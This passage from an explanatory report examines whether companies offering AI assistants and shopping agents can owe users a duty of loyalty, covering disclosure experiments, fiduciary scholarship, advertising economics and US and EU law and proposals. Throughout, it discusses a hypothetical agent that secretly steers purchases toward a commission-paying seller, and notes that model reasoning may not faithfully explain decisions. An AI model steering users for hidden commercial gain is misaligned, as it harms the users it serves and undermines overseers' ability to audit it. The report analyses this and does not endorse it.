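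The participants compared layouts without buying anything, so the results do not show whether labels lead to better purchases. They show, however, that companies shouldn't use AI models in place of people when testing labels. Even the most consistent of eight leading models reversed about a quarter of its judgments when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, and nearly all the models preferred placement at the end of the reply, with or without a label.

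### Which disclosures help

The experiments suggest that people are bad at correcting advice for a bias, so a useful disclosure shouldn't require them to do it. The notice on the shopping agent's payment screen puts Seller A's $450 offer and its commission next to Seller B's cheaper offer for the same item, so the user can compare prices without estimating how far the commission influenced the recommendation. With only a notice that the company "may receive compensation", the user would have to guess at that influence, as the clients in the coin experiment did.

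The alternative has to be a real one. A company could follow the notice's form but show a $600 offer beside the $450 one, making its partner look like a bargain. To prevent this, the company would have to take the alternative from a search that ignores commissions. The method also works less well when the options differ in quality. If the agent says that Seller A's version will last longer, the user is relying on the agent's judgment again, and would do better to get a second opinion from an adviser without the conflict. Sah and colleagues note that people are more likely to follow unconflicted advice when they can easily compare several opinions and see which advisers have conflicts.

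Information about both options isn't always enough to protect users. Most choosers in the lottery experiments could see that A was better and still took B after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest. A neutral notice with two equally prominent buttons should create less pressure than a friendly message in which the assistant explains that its company depends on the commission. The user should also be able to refuse without giving a reason.

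The timing of a disclosure matters because people find it hard to disregard advice they have already heard. A user who learns about the commission before asking for a recommendation can choose another agent. If the disclosure comes after the recommendation, the user already has Seller A in mind. This is an inference from the research on suggested numbers, not a direct comparison of early and late notices.

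### When the agent acts unwatched

A notice can inform a user's decision only if the user reads it before deciding. An agent that restocks a household's supplies might make 40 purchases a month while nobody is watching. Any notice on the payment screen then reaches only the software, and the user sees at most a list of completed orders.

A label can still influence an AI agent when the user never sees it. In the mock-shop experiments described earlier, agents were less likely to choose products marked as sponsored, so a seller's label could protect the user. The label offers little protection when the agent's own company has the sponsorship deal, because that company also controls how the agent treats the label.

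The computer example shows how a user could benefit from a disclosure before letting an adviser decide. If the adviser buys the computer, it uses everything it knows and spends exactly $50 too much every time. That error is smaller than the typical $126 when the user decides based on the adviser's vague advice. A user who knew about the bias could reasonably accept the extra $50 in exchange for the service. But the calculation depends on the bias staying at $50. A company that earns a percentage of each sale may want the user to spend as much as possible, and a user who isn't watching will not notice if the bias grows.

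The user could limit this risk by setting rules in advance, such as letting the agent buy from a commission-paying seller only if no other seller charges less. The agent could then ask the user before making an exception. If only 3 of the 40 purchases needed approval, the user would still save most of the time the agent is supposed to save. If 30 needed it, the user would probably start approving requests without reading them.

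For the remaining purchases, the agent could report any commission afterwards and let the user cancel. The lottery experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, since many people dropped the worse option when they could reconsider in private. But they saw both options again and could switch freely. A shopper would likewise need a report that names the cheaper offer and arrives while a free return is still possible. The agent has to ask before booking a non-refundable flight for the same afternoon.

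## Can a company that profits from its users be loyal to them?

A company that discloses a conflict of interest still has it. If the shopping agent's company earns $40 whenever a user picks the $450 seller, it still gains from that choice after disclosing the payment. Legal scholars first argued about social media companies with similar conflicts. Some think a duty of loyalty could restrain such a company, while others doubt that a company can be loyal to people whose attention or data it sells.

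### Information fiduciaries and their critics

In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, the legal scholar Jack Balkin (2014) sought a way to protect privacy online without violating the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. The law already restricts what doctors and lawyers may do with their clients' secrets. Balkin proposed treating online companies similarly, as "information fiduciaries" with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He likened Facebook to a lawyer only in that people trust both with sensitive information. In his later work, the duties cover any business that collects users' information in return for a service, whether or not the users pay, which would include most AI assistants.

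*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) raised three main objections. The first is that directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, which imposes this fiduciary duty, as Vice Chancellor Laster restated in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). Facebook profits from addictive use, inflammatory posts and weak privacy, so serving users better could cost stockholders money. Khan and Pozen expected directors to put stockholders first, leaving users with a duty that applied only where it did not seriously threaten profits.

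The second objection is that the business model itself creates the conflict of interest. Khan and Pozen write in *Symposium*, their summary of the essay, that Facebook has little reason to put users first as long as advertisers are its only paying customers. They add that a doctor needs a patient's information to help, whereas Facebook could connect people without tracking them across the internet.

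Their third objection is political. If lawmakers call these companies fiduciaries, they may feel they have solved the problem and lose interest in stronger measures, such as breaking companies up or banning certain kinds of income. This fits a press report that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "seemed to perk up" when a senator mentioned information fiduciaries at a 2018 Senate hearing.

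### Do shareholders come first?

*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2021) answers the first objection by distinguishing a company from its directors. Balkin's duty would bind Facebook, while corporate law binds Facebook's directors, so neither would owe two conflicting duties. Directors may pursue profit only by lawful means. If the law required Facebook to be loyal to its users, its directors would have to make sure it complied, and Delaware courts could hold them liable for deliberately ignoring the requirement.

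Tuch points out that banks already owe fiduciary duties to customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders. Goldman Sachs, for example, manages more than $1 trillion for customers to whom it owes such duties. When the bankrupt retailer eToys sued Goldman over the retailer's stock market launch, Goldman denied owing it a fiduciary duty. But neither the bank's briefs nor the court suggested that the directors' duties to shareholders prevented the bank from owing one.

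This is a good answer where the law imposes the duty, but it does less for a promise a company makes voluntarily, such as Anthropic's refusal of advertising, because a board can drop a policy that becomes too expensive. A legal duty also has to make disloyalty unprofitable. Tuch acknowledges that directors who own shares have an extra reason to favour profit, and suggests raising penalties or the chance of detection. If a company makes $40 from a secret deal and has a one in ten chance of being caught, an order to repay the $40 costs it only $4 on average. The penalty would have to exceed $400 to make the deal unprofitable.

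### Would the duty change the business?

Khan and Pozen understood Balkin to rule out dismantling Facebook's targeted advertising. Balkin (2020) replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* that the duty would transform how digital companies do business, and that it does not replace antitrust law. This reply works only if the duty is strict enough to stop some profitable practices. Tuch argues that a duty this strict could produce the changes Khan and Pozen want, which would be a reason for them to support it.

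In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) agree with the critics that exploiting users has become a major part of the internet's business model, and they see this as the reason to require loyalty. Their duty differs from Balkin's, and users could not waive it. Otherwise, an online company could avoid the duty by putting users' consent in its terms of service. Khan and Pozen cite surveys in which more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that the company classified their interests and traits, so those users could not have given informed consent to it.

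Some of the dispute is about how literally to take the word "fiduciary". A scholar who developed a similar idea before Balkin writes on the privacy blog TeachPrivacy that he meant to adapt certain concepts from fiduciary law, not to apply all of it directly.

The objections do not all apply equally to AI assistants. An assistant is closer to a doctor than Facebook is, because it gives individual advice and often needs personal information to do so. Marks likewise thinks the older proposal failed because platform users do not really delegate tasks. But the third objection still applies. A duty of loyalty would leave Amazon owning both the marketplace and the agent that recommends products from it, while a law separating the two businesses would remove that conflict. Such a law would not stop an independent agent from taking secret commissions, though, so lawmakers might need both the duty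 and the separation.

### Which kinds of income conflict with loyalty?

Doctors and lawyers charge fees and are still fiduciaries, so profit alone does not rule out loyalty. The no-profit rule allows a fee that the client has agreed to. Even an agreed fee can influence advice, since a lawyer who bills by the hour earns more from a slow case. But the client knows who is paying, sees the bill and can hire someone else.

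AI companies have more varied sources of income. Suppose a user's dishwasher has stopped draining, and they ask an assistant which new one to buy. The best answer is to clean the filter, which costs nothing.

| Income | What the company earns from the best answer | What the income rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $20 a month | $20, as for any other answer | Keeping subscribers while spending little on computing |
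| Charge for each use | Less than from a long comparison of dishwashers | Longer conversations |
| 5 percent commission from every seller | Nothing, instead of $35 on a $700 dishwasher | Purchases, especially expensive ones |
| Commission from one seller | Nothing | Purchases from that seller |
| Advertising | A little, if an advertisement appears | Attention, clicks and talk about products |
| Sale of data | Whatever a buyer pays to learn that the dishwasher is broken | Collecting and revealing more |

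A subscription creates the least conflict over what to recommend, but the company would still save money by quietly using a weaker model and gain if users found it hard to cancel. It can remain loyal by delivering the service it promised and making it easy to cancel.

When a company earns commissions, its income depends on what it recommends. Even a uniform rate rewards the company for selling a dishwasher to someone who only needs to clean a filter. The company could solve this by passing the commission on to the user and charging a fixed fee for its help. Taking a secret commission from one seller is disloyal on any reading of the no-profit rule.

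Advertising is harder to classify. Khan and Pozen object most to advertising based on people's past behaviour, and Tuch observes that this would leave a loyal company free to sell other kinds. An advertisement matched only to the current question requires less personal data, but it still rewards the company for steering the conversation towards products. That incentive remains even if the company keeps advertisers from influencing its answers, as OpenAI promises to do.

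Selling what users say in confidence is the hardest way of making money to reconcile with loyalty, because it can harm users even when the advice they get is sound. A shop that learns someone's dishwasher has just broken, for example, could charge them more because they are in a hurry. Users can compare a $20 subscription with a $15 one, but they have no similar way to judge what they give up in data.

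### How advertising affects people who never see it

Many AI companies combine subscriptions and advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, October 2026) models a single company that offers several plans. Each plan has a quality q, an advertising intensity α between 0 and 1, and a price. Quality can mean a better model, longer reasoning or a larger message allowance. Users differ in how much they value quality, from θ = 0 to θ = 1, and the company can't tell how much any particular user values it.

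user's benefit = θ × q × (1 − δα) − price

company's profit = price + advertising revenue − q²/2

advertising revenue = λqα + r(α − α²/2)

The last term in the company's profit is the cost of computing. δ is the share of the service's value that full advertising destroys, for example because recommendations get worse or users stop sharing useful context. λ measures how much more the company earns from advertising when the service is better, and r covers advertising income that does not depend on quality.

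Without advertising, the company offers the lower half of users nothing useful, even though most of them would pay something for a useful plan. This is because a good cheap plan would tempt richer customers to switch down, and the company would lose more from them than it gained from the lower half. Advertising changes the calculation because users on a cheap plan also bring in advertising revenue.

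Take one of the paper's examples, with δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15. Working through the formulas gives these groups:

| Users, by how much they value quality | Subscriptions only | With advertising | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Nothing useful | Free plan with full advertising, but nothing useful | None |
| Next 25% | Nothing useful | Useful service with full advertising, at a low price | Gain |
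| Next 17% | Ad-free service | Higher quality with full advertising, at a lower price | Gain |
| Next 18% | Ad-free service | Lower quality with some advertising | Loss |
| Top 15% | Ad-free service | The same service at a higher price | Loss |

The users in the last row never see an advertisement, but those who value quality most pay about 5 percent more. Advertising makes the middle plans worse, so premium users are less tempted to downgrade and the company can charge them more. A subscription therefore does not protect a user from the effects of the company's advertising business.

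A company can profit from its users without being disloyal to them. A lawyer may offer a cheap package and an expensive one, and clients bargain over fees before the relationship begins. The duty of loyalty would matter if the company weakened a plan after people had bought it, or concealed how advertising affects the AI's answers.

### What limits on advertising do

A regulator might respond by capping the intensity of advertising. Advertising then reduces the value of each advertised plan by less, but the company also earns less from the plan and spends less on quality. In the example above, a cap at half the maximum would raise the share of users with no useful service from 25 to about 43 percent, and a ban would raise it to 50 percent.

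In another of the paper's examples, advertising destroys 90 percent of a plan's value (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.18). Users' total benefit is 0.0490 with a moderate cap at 0.78, which is higher than with a ban (0.0417) or no limit (0.0316). For someone with θ = 0.25, the cap cuts the quality that the company supplies from 0.45 to 0.24, but the part that survives the advertising rises from 0.045 to 0.072. A ban would leave that person with nothing useful. So a ban hurts users with low θ, even where it is better than no limit for users as a whole.

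The model is less informative about people who pay nothing. In its main version, the free plan is worthless, and almost everyone with a useful plan pays at least a little. A cap cannot make the free plan worse, but it moves more people onto it.

The model produces a useful free plan only in an extension with three groups of users, the lowest of which would never pay. The company serves this group anyway if advertising revenue is high enough. Suppose the middle group values quality at 0.6, δ is 0.8 and λ is 0.3. The free plan then has a quality of 0.06 when advertising is unlimited, but the model's formula gives a quality of zero under a cap of 0.9. The extension can't measure the loss to free users because it assumes that the lowest group doesn't value quality. Real free users do value the service, so a regulator would need evidence about them before setting a cap.

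Falling computing costs would not necessarily remove the conflict. In the model, cheaper computing improves service and reduces advertising on some plans, but the remaining advertisements can become more valuable. In one of the paper's examples, halving the cost of computing raises total advertising revenue by about 3.6 percent, although no user sees more advertising.

Ji and colleagues did not fit their numbers to any real company. They also assume that the company is a monopoly, that it sticks to its published plans, and that better answers make advertising more valuable. They have only indirect evidence for the last assumption. In a competitive market, premium users could leave instead of paying more.

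### Evidence from financial advisers

Financial advice offers evidence on whether a duty of loyalty can counter the pull of commissions. Insurers typically pay American brokers more for selling expensive annuities, contracts that turn savings into later income. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on investments, were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

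In 2016, the US Department of Labor proposed holding these brokers to a fiduciary standard. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52 percent. Other changes in the market could explain part of the fall, but sales also became more sensitive to expenses, as one would expect if brokers were paying more attention to their clients' costs.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compares sales of deferred annuities on either side of state borders. Some states' courts impose a fiduciary duty on brokers and others do not. Other advisers owe this duty everywhere under federal law, so the paper uses them to check for unrelated differences between the states. The duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. On $100,000 invested for ten years, an increase from 4 to 4.25 percent is worth about $3,600.

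The duty also reduced the number of affected firms in the market, which matters for interpreting the result because a duty can improve advice in two ways. It can make poor advice more expensive to give, for instance through the risk of a lawsuit. It can also raise the fixed costs of doing business, so that some firms leave and the average quality of advice changes. If only fixed costs mattered, a stricter duty might drive out good advisers. Bhattacharya and colleagues found both effects, and in their simulations advice kept improving as the duty became stricter.

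The closest parallel in AI is an agent that earns commissions on complicated products such as insurance. Its users, like annuity buyers, can't easily judge the advice, and its company earns more from some choices than from others. The studies are good evidence that a duty of loyalty can have some effect even when there are commissions.

They say less about advertising, where the company may earn money without recommending anything in particular. Enforcement also differs. An investor's losses can be large enough to justify a claim, and an expert can calculate them from the contract, while a shopper who overpays by $25 will rarely sue. But a regulator that changed one company's AI agent would change the advice given to millions of people at once, whereas brokers have to change one by one.

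A more troubling effect could be a drop in the number of firms. A large AI company can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and records over hundreds of millions of users, but a small company that offers an independent shopping agent cannot. That small company may be the main alternative to an agent with commercial ties. Reducing paperwork for small firms could help, as long as the ban on secret payments applied to everyone.

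### Does loyalty sell?

If users prefer loyal agents, companies might provide them without any legal duty. Aguirre and colleagues expected loyal systems to have a competitive advantage, and a survey cited by Ji and colleagues gives some sign that users care. Of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27 percent said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. An assistant that knows less about its users is less useful to them, so a company that loses their trust may also lose business.

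But users will pay more for loyalty only if they can recognise it. Suppose people would pay $20 a month for a shopping agent they knew to be loyal and $8 for one that steers them. If half of all agents are loyal and nobody can tell which, people will pay about $14. A loyal agent that costs $16 a month to run loses money and closes. A disloyal one with the same costs and $10 a month in commissions makes a profit, even after users realise that only disloyal agents remain and pay just $8. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car.

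Users may prefer a product that serves them worse. In the studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to flattering answers and to some answers with hidden advertisements. Khan and Pozen also note that companies like Facebook have persistently declined to put users first voluntarily, which suggests their boards do not expect it to be profitable.

The market works better where users can check the result. An agent that buys identical goods can earn a reputation for low prices because anyone can look up what other shops charge. Users can also see whether an assistant carries advertisements. They cannot see a commission on a hotel booking or a preference that a model picked up in training, so in those cases a company would need some way to prove its loyalty. It could publish an independent audit, or accept a contractual duty to repay any undisclosed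 commission plus a penalty. A disloyal competitor could copy a slogan about loyalty for free, but under the same contract it would lose money every time someone discovered a hidden commission.

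## What does the law require now, and what is proposed?

Neither the United States nor the European Union imposes a general duty of loyalty on companies that offer AI agents. Both have older rules against misleading consumers, which would prohibit many secret commissions. Because these rules mostly concern deception, a company can often keep a commission if it discloses the conflict of interest.

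The table applies the law in force in December 2026 to the shopping agent that secretly favours a $450 offer over a $425 one.

| Law | In force since | Would it catch the $450 purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the US FTC Act | 1938 for deceptive practices | Probably, but only a federal agency can enforce it |
| FTC Endorsement Guides | Last revised in 2023; guidance, not law | Yes if the agent recommends the seller, doubtful if it buys silently |
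| US duties of investment advisers | 1940 | Only if the item were an investment |
| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | May 2025 | Only if such a chatbot advertised the item |
| EU rules on unfair commercial practices | 2007, with rules on paid rankings since 2022 | Probably |
| EU AI Act's transparency duties | August 2026 | No |
| EU Digital Markets Act's ban on self-preferencing | March 2024 for the first companies | No, because the seller is a separate company |

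### American consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, and leaving out a fact can be enough. A company that advertises a personal buyer and hides its deal with a seller fits this description well.

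In 2020, the FTC accused LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, of calling its rankings objective while selling places in them. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. The shopping agent differs mainly in that it chooses a product from its ranking for the user instead of showing the ranking.

The ban on unfair practices could apply even if the company had made no misleading claim. The FTC would have to show that the practice caused substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, and users can't avoid a loss they never hear about. Genasci Smith and colleagues think that conflicts between the providers and users of AI agents could support an unfairness case. But they note that the FTC's AI cases in 2024 concerned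 exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer", and that it is unclear how the agency will treat agents.

Section 5 gives the overcharged user no right to sue. The FTC has also had more trouble getting consumers' money back since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ruled out the method the agency had used most. Many state consumer laws allow individuals to sue, but few people would do so over $25.

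The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how section 5 applies to recommendations. An endorser must clearly disclose a connection to a seller if the audience would not expect it and it might affect how much weight they give the endorsement. The 2023 revision extended the definition of an endorser to something that only appears to be a person, which makes the guides easier to apply to chatbots. If the shopping agent told the user that the $450 seller was the best choice, the commission would probably have to be disclosed. If the agent bought the item without comment, there might be no endorsement, even though the user would have lost the same amount. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt whether regulators will enforce the guides when agents act without the consumer's direct involvement.

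### When the investment adviser is software

American law is stricter about investments. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a firm paid to advise clients on securities owes them a fiduciary duty, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies this duty to robo-advisers, which manage portfolios with software. The firm must eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for clients to give informed consent.

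In 2022, three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over a robo-adviser. Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory fee, but the software kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab's bank held that cash and earned money by lending it out. According to the SEC, the company's own analyses showed that this much cash would leave clients worse off under most market conditions, and Schwab had not told them. The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the findings.

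The case shows that a regulator can enforce a duty of loyalty without deciding what software knows or intends. Schwab's staff had set the cash levels, and the company's records showed why. If the shopping agent had bought a fund instead of an ordinary product, and the fund's manager had secretly paid the commission, the agent's company would probably have breached the same duty. The duty may not cover a general-purpose assistant that occasionally comments on a user's shares, because the assistant's provider may not count as an investment adviser.

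### State chatbot laws

Utah has one of the few laws that directly regulate advertising by a chatbot. House Bill 452, which took effect in May 2025, covers chatbots that offer something like therapy. Such a chatbot may advertise a product in a conversation only if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any deal behind it. The company may not use what the user typed to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. It also may not sell or share users' messages, with limited exceptions. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation.

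If a user tells such a chatbot that they can't sleep, the company may not use that message to choose a mattress advertisement, even if the advertisement is labeled. This goes further than most consumer law, because disclosure does not make the practice legal. This law does not protect a user who says the same thing to a general-purpose assistant, unless the company presents that assistant as a source of therapy or a reasonable person would take it for one.

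Other state laws deal with different problems. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a user might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It does not regulate commissions. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that the replacement limits companies' obligations to transparency. They add that state laws like this apply to decisions in listed areas such as jobs, housing and insurance, so they would not cover ordinary purchases.

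### European rules

The EU's AI Act probably does little to protect the user in the shopping agent example. Its transparency rules require providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but the user already knows that. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Spending an unnecessary $25 is unlikely to count as significant harm.

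The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits better. It bans traders from hiding information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Since 2022, it has also banned outright showing search results without disclosing that a seller paid for a higher place. The amending directive explains that this payment can be indirect, such as an increased commission on each sale. If the agent had shown a list with the $450 offer at the top, this ban would fit the case almost exactly.

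An agent that buys without showing a list is again a harder case, because the company could argue that it gave the user no search results. The general rule on omissions could still apply, since a user who knew about the deal might have chosen another agent or never authorised the purchase. EU countries must also give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, so the user would not depend entirely on a regulator.

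The Digital Markets Act applies only to "gatekeepers", very large companies designated by the European Commission, and only to the services named in the designation. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies. This rule would apply if Amazon's marketplace put Amazon's own brands first, but the $450 seller is an outside partner. The same article also requires a gatekeeper to rank products on fair and non-discriminatory terms. That might prohibit a secret deal if the company behind the agent were a gatekeeper and its designation covered the ranking.

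### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled that an AI company owes its chatbot's users a fiduciary duty. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the best-known American ruling on harm from a chatbot, a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go forward, including product liability and negligence. Those claims are closer to a duty of care than to a duty of loyalty, because they concern whether the product was dangerous, not whose interests it served.

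Scholars disagree about whether courts would go further without new legislation. Marks thinks common-law courts could already recognise a duty of loyalty case by case. Genasci Smith and colleagues think this unlikely, because users do not control developers or deployers in the way agency law requires, so they want a statute or regulation. The UK Supreme Court's refusal to impose a duty of loyalty on car dealers in *Hopcraft* supports their doubt, at least for companies that openly sell things.

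### The FTC's proposed statement on steering

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on how section 5 applies to companies that secretly steer their AI systems. According to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026), the FTC believes a company is likely to deceive consumers if it steers outputs away from the objectives users set or reasonably expect, unless it adequately discloses this. The FTC lists profit as one of the motives for such steering. On this wording, the $450 purchase is clearly deceptive.

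The proposal distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, which are false statements that AI systems produce because of their technical limits. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC is generally less concerned about hallucinations. This distinction resembles the one between a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. It would be hard to classify a preference for certain sellers that a model picked up by accident, particularly if the company later noticed it and left it in place.

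A company could avoid liability through disclosure if the disclosure was prominent enough to change what consumers expect and not buried in the terms of service. The statement therefore would not require the shopping company to give up its deal, but the experiments on disclosure give reason to doubt that a notice alone would protect its users.

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which grew out of a presidential order against state AI laws, focuses on "ideological" objectives more than on commercial steering. The FTC argues that a law such as Colorado's could push companies to alter accurate answers to avoid liability for discrimination, and that federal law may override state laws that require deception. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object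 that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". They want the agency to withdraw the statement and concentrate on protecting consumers.

Their objection is much weaker against a rule about commissions, because the FTC could decide whether a company hid a payment by reading a contract, without settling a political dispute about what is true. A statement limited to undisclosed commercial interests would keep the part most useful to shoppers.

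The comment period closed on 31 July, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final statement would not be a new law. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency issues.

### The SEC rule that never took effect

In July 2023, the SEC voted three to two to propose new duties for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology when dealing with investors. A firm would have had to check whether its technology took the firm's own interests into account. If it put those interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it.

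Suppose a trading app earns money on every trade, and its software learns which notifications make people trade more. Under the proposal, disclosing how it earned its money would not have been enough to let the company keep using those notifications. The SEC argued that such systems can be too complex, and can adapt to each investor too quickly, for disclosure to work well. The proposal resembled Lange's remedy for conflicts of interest.

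Brokers, advisers and the two dissenting commissioners attacked the proposal's breadth. It covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, which critics argued could include an ordinary spreadsheet. They also objected that it abandoned the SEC's usual approach of letting investors accept a conflict after proper disclosure. A narrower definition could have resolved the first objection, but the second challenged the rule's purpose, because the SEC was proposing it for cases where it thought disclosure would fail.

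The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others, after a change of administration and leadership. It said any future action would need a new proposal. Advisers still owe the older fiduciary duty that the SEC had enforced against Schwab.

### The AI AGENT Act

The most detailed American proposal for AI agents is a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a discussion draft for comment on 29 June. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Genasci Smith and colleagues still described it as a draft in August. The bill has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

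The provisions described here come from the June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced bill (2026) describes the same main duties.

The bill covers a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user expressly authorises to deal on their behalf with an online platform that has more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. An agent that shops on Amazon would be covered, but one that bought the $450 item from a small shop's own website might not be. A chatbot that only gives advice also seems to fall outside the definition, even if its users rely on it heavily.

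The bill assumes that most users will get their agents from independent companies, but it also covers agents that platforms offer themselves. It treats anyone who runs an agent on their own computer as a provider, so they would have to register with the FTC before using the agent on a large platform.

Under the loyalty clause, an agent may not act in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and it may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

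The first of these rules has a gap because the bill defines the agent as software, which gains nothing from a $40 commission. A court would probably read the clause to include the company's gain, but it would not need to, because the other rules also cover the $450 purchase. The user foreseeably loses $25, and users don't expect an agent buying for them to choose the more expensive of two identical items.

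If both sellers charge $425 and one pays a commission, the bill probably allows the company to keep it, since the user loses nothing. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, an undated summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, says affiliate links might be acceptable if the agent has not put its own interests ahead of the consumer's. The bill is therefore more lenient than the traditional no-profit rule. It also does not expressly require the agent to tell the user about a commission. The agent must keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request, but the record of a purchase need not mention a cheaper offer the agent rejected.

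An agent may collect, use and share a user's data only as far as the delegated service reasonably requires. It may not use, share or keep that data for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose. If a user told the agent they could spend $500, the company could not sell that figure or use it to target them later.

According to Warner's summary, providers could still earn money from contextual advertising, which does not depend on tracking people, but this seems to conflict with the text. An advertisement matched to a user's current request uses what the user has just told the agent, and the text bans using such data for advertising. The FTC would have to resolve the conflict in its regulations, or Congress could clarify the text.

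**Users could not waive these protections** through a contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". Richards and Hartzog recommended the same rule for privacy law, but traditional fiduciary law accepts informed consent. The bill does not address what happens if a user sees both offers, learns about the $40 commission and still prefers the $450 seller. The company could argue that its agent was following the user's directions, so there was nothing to waive.

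**Registration and enforcement.** A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agent could use a platform's special interface for agents. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or an approved certification body would then evaluate each registration within 180 days. Certified agents would be presumed to comply unless someone proved otherwise. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but all of its revenue could come from the industry as a whole.

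The FTC could remove a disloyal provider from the register or seek fines, and it would count each affected user as a separate violation. Fines for knowingly breaking an FTC rule can exceed $50,000 per violation. A company that secretly earned $40 from each of 1,000 users would gain $40,000 but could in theory be fined more than $50 million. Courts rarely impose fines near the maximum, but the threat could deter a company that expected to be caught only occasionally.

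The company would have to take reasonable measures to keep its agents loyal. The bill attributes the agents' violations to the company when there is a "pattern or practice", so the company would not automatically be liable for every bad purchase. A single $450 purchase might be an accident, but a deal that influenced thousands of purchases would clearly be a pattern. Users could complain to the FTC, but the bill gives them no right to sue. The bill also does not specify who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine's example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than they expected.

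**Access to platforms.** In return for these duties, registered agents would gain a right of access to large platforms, which would have to let them act for users on fair terms and could not give their own agents better access. Amazon could no longer exclude Meta's Muse just because it preferred customers to use Alexa for Shopping. It could still refuse an agent for security reasons, but would have to report the refusal to the FTC, which could overrule it. Goodman (below) notes that the EU has had difficulty enforcing similar access rules against Meta and Apple.

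### Can anyone verify compliance?

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that the technology for governing agents as the bill requires does not yet exist. Regulators would need reliable records of what an agent did and why, but a model's written reasoning is not a dependable account of how it reached a decision. When several agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. An agent may also misjudge what its user wants, and that mistake can look just like favouritism.

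This is a serious problem for preferences a model learned in training. It matters less for the shopping company's deal, because an auditor could check the company's contracts and test the agent without an explanation from the model. The FTC could therefore start with paid conflicts while methods for detecting subtler ones improve.

Goodman does not think the missing technology is a decisive obstacle either. A legal requirement can push companies and researchers to develop it, provided a capable institution backs the requirement. She also has doubts about the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, which makes the FTC more political. An agency that decides which agents may enter large platforms could favour companies on good terms with the government. Independent certifiers would reduce that risk only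 partly, because the FTC would choose them and could still remove providers from the register.

### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty that would bind both developers and deployers. It has at least four parts:

- **Disclosure.** Companies would disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent's decisions.
- **No harmful steering.** Agents could not favour the company's own products or its partners in ways that materially undermine the user's interests.
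- **Limits on data.** Companies would use what they learn during a task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use.
- **Consent to risky actions.** Agents would need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive areas such as financial services.

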